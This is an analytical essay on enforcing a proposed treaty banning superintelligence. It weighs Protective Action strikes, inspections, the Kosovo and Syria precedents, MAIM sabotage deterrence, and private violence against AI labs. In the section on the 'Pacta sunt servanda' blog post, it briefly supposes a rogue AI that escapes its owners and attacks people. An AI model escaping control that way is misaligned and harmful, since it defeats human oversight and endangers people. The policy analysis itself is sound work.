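Scher and colleagues also describe ways to make leaving the treaty harder without military force. The United States and China could install switches that let either country permanently shut down the other's chips. Manufacturers could build chips that need regular approval from several governments to keep working, or the parties could place their main data centres in third countries. A party would consent to these arrangements by adopting them, and nobody would have to cross a border to use them. However, they would be tempting targets for hackers,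 and a switch used by mistake could shut down hospitals and banks that depended on the same chips.

### A hidden cluster, first in a party and then in a non-party

Suppose Country A has joined the treaty but has no seat on the Executive Council. At noon on a Monday, an engineer reports that a former aluminium smelter there holds 10,000 unregistered H100s. The chips alone would draw about seven megawatts, and satellite images show unusual heat. Another party complains to Country A within the hour and requests a challenge inspection.

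If the chips began a forbidden run at noon and worked at full speed, they would pass the cap at about 4 p.m. on Tuesday. Country A has until midnight that night to acknowledge the complaint and until Saturday to explain itself. If the United States and China approve an inspection at noon on Tuesday, Country A must open the site by noon on Wednesday.

If it does, the inspectors still have to work out what the chips have been used for, and Scher acknowledges that benign and dangerous AI work can be hard to tell apart. If they find a forbidden run, Country A must halt it, and the Council can make it give up the hardware. These measures are all based on obligations that Country A accepted when it joined.

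If Country A keeps the gates shut, it breaks a second obligation. The other parties may cut off its supply of chips and take countermeasures. The Council may recommend a Protective Action, and one party may then destroy the cluster with malware or a missile. The attacker would argue that Country A had agreed to this in advance, that a collective body had recommended it, and that the strike hit only the forbidden machines. Few treaties could offer a stronger case for advance consent. Country A would reply that it had withdrawn its consent before the strike, and many international lawyers would agree.

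Now suppose the same smelter is in Country B, which never joined the treaty. The 36-hour and five-day deadlines do not apply. The Council may ask Country B for information but has no right to send inspectors. Country B probably got its chips from smugglers, since the coalition would not have sold them. Such smuggling is quite possible, because Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and a million H100s had reached China illegally by 2025.

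The coalition could respond at once with export controls and sanctions, and could ask flag states for permission to search ships carrying more chips. It could also take its evidence to the Security Council. If the Council authorised force, a strike would be lawful even without Country B's consent. If Russia vetoed the resolution, the coalition would have to claim self-defence even though the cluster had not been used to attack anyone. The plea of necessity might excuse some mild sabotage, but probably not a bombing.

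A strike without that authority would probably be an armed attack on Country B. Country B could then defend itself, and its allies could help. The parties' promise not to retaliate would not bind Country B or its allies.

### Designs that depend less on force

Other proposed treaties rely on different penalties or leave them undecided. In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, which would ban AI development above a set amount of computing power. They left the enforcement body to later negotiations, which made the text easier to support but postponed the hardest bargaining.

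Miotti's campaign group, ControlAI, published a fuller plan, *A Narrow Path*, in 2024. It would create an international commission to set limits on AI, a tribunal to hear disputes and a joint research laboratory. National regulators would do much of the daily supervision. This is a weak point, because a regulator under pressure from its government or a favoured company might overlook one under-reported training run after another without the country ever openly breaking the treaty. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Miotti urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

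A treaty can also regulate development without banning it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a conditional treaty, under which companies could build advanced systems only if they met agreed safety requirements. Its penalties would fall mainly on companies, and a government can close a company's laboratory without breaking international law. These penalties work only if the company's host government wants to enforce the rules.

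*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* suggests considering an international monopoly, in which only one shared project could develop advanced AI. Many scholars and officials favoured the same solution for atomic energy in the 1940s. A monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring, because any large project outside it would be forbidden and inspectors would not have to judge what each one was doing. It could also erode national sovereignty, and someone would still have to stop any rival project. The paper finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute, which is a concern for every treaty described here.

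*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, is more hopeful about enforcement. It argues that the beliefs that might lead the United States to race for superintelligence also imply that a race would be disastrous, because it could provoke a war or produce a superintelligence that nobody controls. Rational governments would then face what Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, in which each would rather both stop than win the race, but will race if it expects the other to.

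Suppose each government assigns a value of 4 to a joint halt, 3 to winning by racing alone, 1 to a race between both, and 0 to losing by halting alone. If it thinks the other will halt with probability *p*, halting is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so halting is better when *p* is above one half. Inspections that make each side more confident that the other will halt could therefore sustain the treaty with hardly any punishment. But if winning were worth 5, each government would do better by racing whatever the other did, and only a penalty could change that.

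The argument therefore depends on what leaders believe about superintelligence. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* likewise predicts that rogue states would have much less reason to cheat if they understood the danger, since "they don't want to die either". A leader who was certain of the danger would need little deterring, but one who thought the risk was ten per cent might still gamble, particularly if a rival seemed close to building superintelligence first. Scher and colleagues want the threat of force for leaders like this, though inspections would probably do more to restrain the others.

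### What international lawyers said in 2026

International lawyers began to respond in earnest in the autumn of 2026, mostly on regulation. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that technology executives' warnings about AI make international legal efforts to regulate it urgent. Harold Koh was the US State Department's legal adviser under President Obama.

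Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development and release of the most advanced systems in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. If they are right, the case for early force is weaker, because audits would offer a peaceful alternative.

In October, the blog Future of Citizenship published *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?*, a post on how international law applies to using force to stop rogue AI. The title adds "by AI?" to the Latin maxim that agreements must be kept. "Rogue" could describe a machine that has escaped its owners and may be attacking people without any state's approval, or a forbidden project run deliberately by a government that may not have attacked anyone. These cases raise different legal problems, but Article XII permits Protective Actions in both without distinguishing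 between them.

Another proposal, published on Völkerrechtsblog, starts from China's July 2025 call for a world AI organisation. It describes a treaty body that would harmonise safety standards, monitor compliance and help countries share technology. Such a body could supply the inspectors and neutral findings that Article XII lacks, and governments could create it without first agreeing on when to use military force against one another.

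### Where the United States and China stand

Scher and colleagues outline a route to their treaty in stages. The American and Chinese leaders would first issue a joint declaration on responsible AI, building on their 2024 agreement to limit AI's control over nuclear weapons. The two governments would then set up secure lines of communication, exchange confidential reports on their most dangerous systems and give notice of large training runs. They would negotiate a training ban in the third stage.

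By early December 2026 the American and Chinese governments were discussing AI at the highest level but had not announced a cap on training or a system of mutual inspection. They also remained deeply suspicious of each other. Gunitsky notes that in September China's state security minister called American AI a serious risk to Chinese infrastructure.

Other governments added some pressure that month, when world leaders at the UN called for the race to superintelligence to slow down. In a *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions. In the plan Scher and colleagues propose, Article XII would take effect only in the fourth stage, after the two countries had tested their inspections on each other.

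## How an enforced treaty differs from unilateral action outside the law

Unilateral extralegal action means coercion by a state or group of states that is not backed by a treaty, a Security Council decision or a valid claim of self-defence. Even a coalition of thirty countries can act unilaterally in this sense. A missile strike under the draft AI treaty would look the same from the ground as one by a government acting on its own, so any difference lies in what happens before and after the strike.

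### Seven criteria

Seven questions help to place a particular use of force:

- Prior rule: did a rule forbid the conduct before anyone threatened to punish it?
- Consent: did the target accept the rule, and also this way of enforcing it?
- Independent finding: did someone other than the attacker establish the breach?
- Authority: did a body with the legal power to permit the action permit it?
- Proportionate means: did the enforcers do no more than they needed to do to stop the breach?
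- Review: can anyone examine the action afterwards and make the enforcers pay if they were wrong?
- Equal application: does the rule bind the enforcers too?

An action can meet some of these criteria and fail others. In 2011 the Security Council authorised force to protect Libyan civilians, so NATO's air campaign had authority. Russia and China objected to the means, complaining that NATO used the campaign to help overthrow the government.

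Force used without consent or authority is unlawful unless it is valid self-defence, however careful the attackers were. The other criteria are mostly matters of degree. A strike that hits one building after an inspectors' report is easier to defend than one that hits twenty after a rumour, even if both break the UN Charter.

A treaty can set a rule in advance and provide for inspectors and a review procedure, but only its parties have consented to it. Inspecting a party's data centre is different in kind from unilateral action, and so is a government's closure of a laboratory under its own law. When a coalition bombs a non-party without the UN Security Council's permission, its action differs from unilateral action only in degree.

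### Kosovo

In 1998 Yugoslav forces fighting ethnic Albanian rebels in Kosovo, then a Serbian province, drove many civilians from their homes. The Security Council demanded an end to the violence under Chapter VII but did not authorise force, which Russia and China opposed. NATO bombed Yugoslavia anyway, for 78 days from March 1999, until Yugoslav forces agreed to leave the province. Two days into the campaign, the Council voted twelve to three against a Russian-backed resolution condemning it. Rejecting the resolution did not authorise the bombing, but the vote showed that many governments sympathised.

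An independent commission led by the South African judge Richard Goldstone reported on the Kosovo intervention in 2000. According to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, it concluded that the intervention was illegal because the UN Security Council had not approved it, but legitimate because diplomacy had been exhausted. The commission drew "a valuable lesson of skepticism and caution" from the intervention and did not see it as the start of an era of humanitarian wars. It wanted governments to clarify the law.

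NATO had good evidence from UN reports and outside monitors that Yugoslav forces were abusing civilians in Kosovo. Its bombing is harder to defend. The bombing killed about 500 civilians by Human Rights Watch's count, and Serbian forces expelled hundreds of thousands of Albanians after it began.

Several bodies reviewed the war afterwards, but they had little power. Yugoslavia sued ten NATO members at the International Court of Justice, which eventually decided it had no jurisdiction. The prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia looked into the bombing and declined to open an investigation. Goldstone's commission could publish its opinion but not issue orders. Its verdict also came a year after the war, so it gives little guidance to a government deciding whether to start one. A government that expects its war to be judged legitimate later may be wrong, and is probably not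 the best judge of that.

### The strikes on Syria in 2017 and 2018

On 7 April 2017 the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the Shayrat air base in Syria. It said Syria had launched the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun from the base three days earlier. On 14 April 2018 American, British and French forces struck three sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons, a week after an attack on the town of Douma.

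The strikes on Syria enforced an existing treaty rule. Syria and the states that attacked it were all parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the targets had some connection with the breach. But neither the convention nor the Security Council had authorised force.

In *Syria action* (2018), the UK government relied on humanitarian intervention and did not claim to be enforcing the treaty. It had already relied on humanitarian intervention in *Chemical weapon use by Syrian regime* (August 2013). Hansard's *Monday 16th April 2018* (2018) records a minister telling the House of Lords that Britain had used the same justification for Kosovo.

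The government argued that the 2018 strikes met each of its three conditions. It said Syria's repeated chemical attacks, including one that killed up to 75 people in Douma, had caused extreme distress and made further attacks highly likely. In its view, there was no practicable alternative, because Russia had vetoed an investigation that week and neither sanctions nor the 2017 strike had stopped the attacks. It also argued that the force was limited because it was aimed only at specific chemical weapons targets.

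Dapo Akande, a professor of international law at Oxford, wrote *The Legality of the UK's Air Strikes on the Assad Government* (2018) as a rebuttal for the deputy leader of the opposition Labour Party. He argued that the legal doctrine of humanitarian intervention does not exist. He found that Britain, Belgium and Denmark were the only European states that supported it. The Group of 77, which represents about 130 mostly developing countries, had expressly rejected it in 2000. The United States and France offered no legal justification for their part in the strikes.

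Akande added that Britain failed its own test. The first condition requires evidence generally accepted by the international community, but the attack came before OPCW inspectors had reached Douma. He also doubted that the strikes were designed to bring immediate relief. And Britain could have asked the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, to endorse the strikes under a 1950 procedure for when the Council is deadlocked. Lawyers disagree about whether the Assembly's endorsement could make force lawful, but a vote would have tested Britain's claim to wide support.

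Investigators later confirmed what the states that bombed Syria had claimed, blaming the Syrian government in October 2017 for the chemical attack on Khan Shaykhun and in January 2023 for the one on Douma. But the United States and Britain had been just as confident about Iraq's weapons in 2003, and they were wrong. Governments find out whether such claims are right by waiting for inspectors.

Britain's stated aims also conflict with its third condition, which allows force only to relieve suffering "and for no other purpose". The UK government's *Syria action* background note said the strikes were also meant to strengthen the international norm against chemical weapons. The government could answer that a stronger norm protects future victims, but by that reasoning almost any punishment for breaking a weapons ban would count as humanitarian relief.

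Akande is right about the law, because a customary exception needs wide acceptance and this one has very little. A moral difficulty remains. As a parliamentary committee argued in *The Responsibility to Protect (R2P) and Humanitarian Intervention*, when a state manifestly fails to protect its citizens, other countries' inaction often leads to appalling suffering.

### How four cases compare

| | Kosovo, 1999 | Iraq, 2003 | Syria, 2017–18 | Iran, 2026 |
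|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior rule | Council demands | Disarmament resolutions | Chemical weapons ban | NPT safeguards |
| Consent to force | No | No | No | No |
| Independent finding first | Largely | Past breaches, but no stockpiles | No, it came later | Safeguards breach, but no weapon |
| Authority | No | No, in most lawyers' view | No | No |
| Proportionate means | Disputed | No | Broadly | Doubtful |
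| Review | Independent commission without powers | National inquiries | Parliamentary committee | None that binds the attackers |
| Rule binds the enforcers | Yes | Partly, as they held nuclear weapons | Yes | No, as both had nuclear weapons |

Kosovo and Syria score better than Iraq and Iran, although all four lack consent and authority. A prior rule does little to distinguish them, since every attacker could point to one. The scores are judgements, and defenders of the Iran war would reject the comparison because they consider the war self-defence.

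### Tests for deciding when force is legitimate

After the invasion of Iraq, the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, asked a High-level Panel of former officials to rethink collective security. Its 2004 report, *A More Secure World*, proposed five criteria for the Security Council to apply before it authorises force:

1. The threat is serious and clear enough to justify force.
2. The main purpose is to stop that threat, whatever other motives there may be.
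3. Every non-military option has been tried, or there are reasonable grounds for thinking it would fail.
4. The scale, length and intensity of the action are the minimum necessary.
5. The action has a reasonable chance of success and is unlikely to do more harm than doing nothing.

Under the Panel's proposal, a government that met these criteria would still need the Council's approval for preventive force. The Panel said a state with good evidence for such force should present it to the Council, and that if the Council refused, there would by definition be time for other strategies. It thought a right to act alone would be too dangerous, since "allowing one to so act is to allow all". World leaders did not adopt the criteria at their 2005 summit.

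The Panel's criteria would restrain the enforcers of a superintelligence ban less than they appear to. If the alternative is human extinction, the threat could not be more serious, and almost any attack does less harm than doing nothing. Nearly all the restraint then has to come from requiring evidence that the particular project is dangerous, and the criteria do not specify how much evidence is enough.

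In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane argued that preventive force might sometimes be justified, but only within institutions that hold governments responsible for their claims. Before acting, a government would have to present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to a later review, in which an impartial commission would examine the territory and report on whether the evidence was sound. If the attackers had been wrong, they would face penalties, such as compensating the victims. If they had been right, the states that opposed the action would bear some of the costs, to discourage obstruction. If the Council failed to act, a coalition of democratic states could decide instead, under similar rules.

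Under this scheme, the United States and Britain would have owed Iraq compensation once searchers found no stockpiles. The prospect of paying might have made both governments more careful with their intelligence. Review would be harder after a strike on an AI project. A commission could check whether the chips existed and perhaps what they were computing, but not whether the finished model would have been a superintelligence. It would therefore be hard to punish a government for exaggerating the danger, though the commission could still punish one for lying about a data centre.

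Powerful states could also escape the scheme. Nobody can make the United States or China pay compensation, and either can veto a Council resolution ordering it to pay. The coalition of democracies would not help, because China would see a vote by American allies as an American decision. Drafters could require governments to deposit money before they act, so that it need not be collected afterwards, but losing a deposit will not deter a government that believes it is preventing extinction.

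States can also use any exception as a pretext. The University of Surrey's *Air Strikes on Syria* notes that states have used humanitarian intervention to justify operations whose main purpose was barely humanitarian. D'Alessandra gives Iran as a recent example. In January 2026 President Trump promised to help Iranian protesters as their government killed thousands of them. By the time the United States attacked, about a month after the killings peaked, his administration had turned to demands about Iran's nuclear programme. She concludes that protecting the protesters could not have been the motive for the war.

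Supporters of limited exceptions can reply that governments invent pretexts under strict rules too, as Russia did in Ukraine, and that a required review would expose those pretexts. This is a better argument for reviews than for exceptions, because the UN could review a war without first giving the attacker a possible right to start it.

### Deterrence with no treaty

Rivals might restrain each other without any of these institutions. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes one such arrangement, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, any state that bids aggressively to dominate AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, so no state makes the bid.

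Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that states have both a strong reason and the means to stop a rival from developing superintelligence. A state that alone had superintelligence might be able to disable its rivals' nuclear weapons, and one that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Leading AI projects are vulnerable to attack because they depend on huge data centres, poorly protected software and fragile chip supply chains. Since states will be tempted to attack anyway, Hendrycks and Khoja want them to agree on steps that make the attacks more predictable. Rivals would start with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, and use physical strikes only as a last resort. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that such a regime may arise by default, but says it will be stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can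 sabotage it.

Legally, MAIM fails most of the seven criteria. No rule forbids the target's work, the target has not consented, and each government decides for itself when to act. Some of the milder sabotage might avoid the ban on force, but physical strikes would not. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* says that corrupting a rival's training data would usually not count as a use of force, though other limits would apply. MAIM does treat the two leading powers more equally than the Security Council could treat the rest of the world, because neither power can veto sabotage by the other.

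Hendrycks and Khoja reject the charge that such threats are aggressive and call them self-defence, arguing that the pursuit of dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". Under current law, trying to become more powerful is not an armed attack, even if the power would be overwhelming. They expect norms to change as governments understand the danger. That may happen, but the expectation does not make a strike lawful now.

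#### Whether the threat would work

Nuclear deterrence responds to an unmistakable event. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the comparison with AI fails because AI capabilities grow in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement would be a clear enough red line. David Abecassis, who helped draft the AI treaty, objects that such a process might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, it would take months to years.

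American officials have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja take this policy as proof that a vague red line can deter, since no rival has brought down the American power grid. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the same policy would also deter China from sabotaging an American AI project. If the policy works as well as Hendrycks and Khoja think, it weakens MAIM.

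A state may also struggle to tell how close a rival is to superintelligence. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published in AI Frontiers, argues that counting chips and data centres probably does not reveal this. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from MIRI, whose researchers drafted the AI treaty, calls this circular because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

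The essay also doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100 and spends 5 on trying. If sabotage stops the project with probability *q*, trying is worth 100(1 − *q*) − 5, and giving up is worth 0. The government will give up only if it thinks sabotage succeeds more than 95 per cent of the time. If the saboteur also inflicts harm worth 50 whenever it succeeds, the threshold falls to about 63 per cent. But inflicting that extra harm means attacking something other than the AI project, and the threat begins to look like a threat of war.

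Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even against a rival that refuses to stop. Each act of sabotage slows the project and forces the rival to spend money on protecting it, and a rival that keeps going despite repeated warnings reveals its intentions. This is a reasonable case that MAIM can delay a rival, but it falls far short of showing that malfunction is "assured", the word used in MAIM's full name. Delay alone may not be worth the risk of a war between nuclear powers.

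Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, thinks the risk is too high. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other without nuclear weapons, and that each would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment that would give one country total power. He therefore recommends that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make their own infrastructure harder to disable. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend resilience.

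Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, want states to avoid protecting their AI projects too well. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains their concern that if projects become resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles will remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Mazarr's plan would make a first strike less tempting, but it would also let both countries keep building, which would not reassure anyone who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it.

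Hendrycks and Khoja present MAIM partly as a route to a treaty. They doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without a way to detect and stop cheating, and they say that the more stable forms of MAIM would include verification and enforcement. The MIRI essay proposes earlier red lines, based on chip production and concentrations of computing power, which are easier to monitor. With these measures in place, the two governments would have agreed on a prohibition and on inspections, so MAIM would be much like the treaty it was meant to make unnecessary.

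### Private violence against AI companies

Yudkowsky wants governments to be willing to bomb data centres but opposes private attacks on the companies that own them. One reason is the contrast he draws in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* between predictable force and chaotic violence, because nobody can reliably avoid an attacker who follows private rules. Private violence also would not achieve the treaty's purpose, since an arsonist who destroyed one company's laboratory would leave its competitors at work in several countries. The attack would probably make governments less willing to listen to anyone who shared the arsonist's fears.

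The book's supplement, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, likewise assigns military force to "signatory nations". It says that saving the human race ought to justify limited military action, or even war if the other country escalates. Critics of this language worry that a frightened reader who believes extinction is close and governments are doing nothing may see little reason to wait for a treaty. The worry is plausible, since OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in November 2025 after a reported threat from a former member of Stop AI, a protest group that is committed to non-violence and had disowned him.

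This objection doesn't refute the advocates' argument, because a warning can be true even if someone reacts to it badly, and believing it gives nobody a reason to do something that would not help. But the claim that private violence would not help would be weaker if one laboratory were years ahead of all the others, so it can't be the only reason to reject such violence. The stronger reason is that a private attacker decides alone who is guilty and how much harm they deserve, with no duty to hear the other side. Even someone who is right about the danger has no authority to make that decision for everyone else.

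Most enforcement under a treaty would be easy to distinguish from private violence. A government would pass a law, inspectors would find an illegal computing cluster, and the police would shut it down, leaving the company free to challenge them in court. The distinction is harder to draw when the target is in a country that never joined the treaty. A coalition that bombs the target without the Security Council's approval can still negotiate, announce its conditions and stop when the country complies, which a private attacker is unlikely to do. But the coalition has decided for itself that it may use force. Advocates who reject private violence because it is lawless would therefore have to oppose such strikes or accept that some of the force they support is also lawless.
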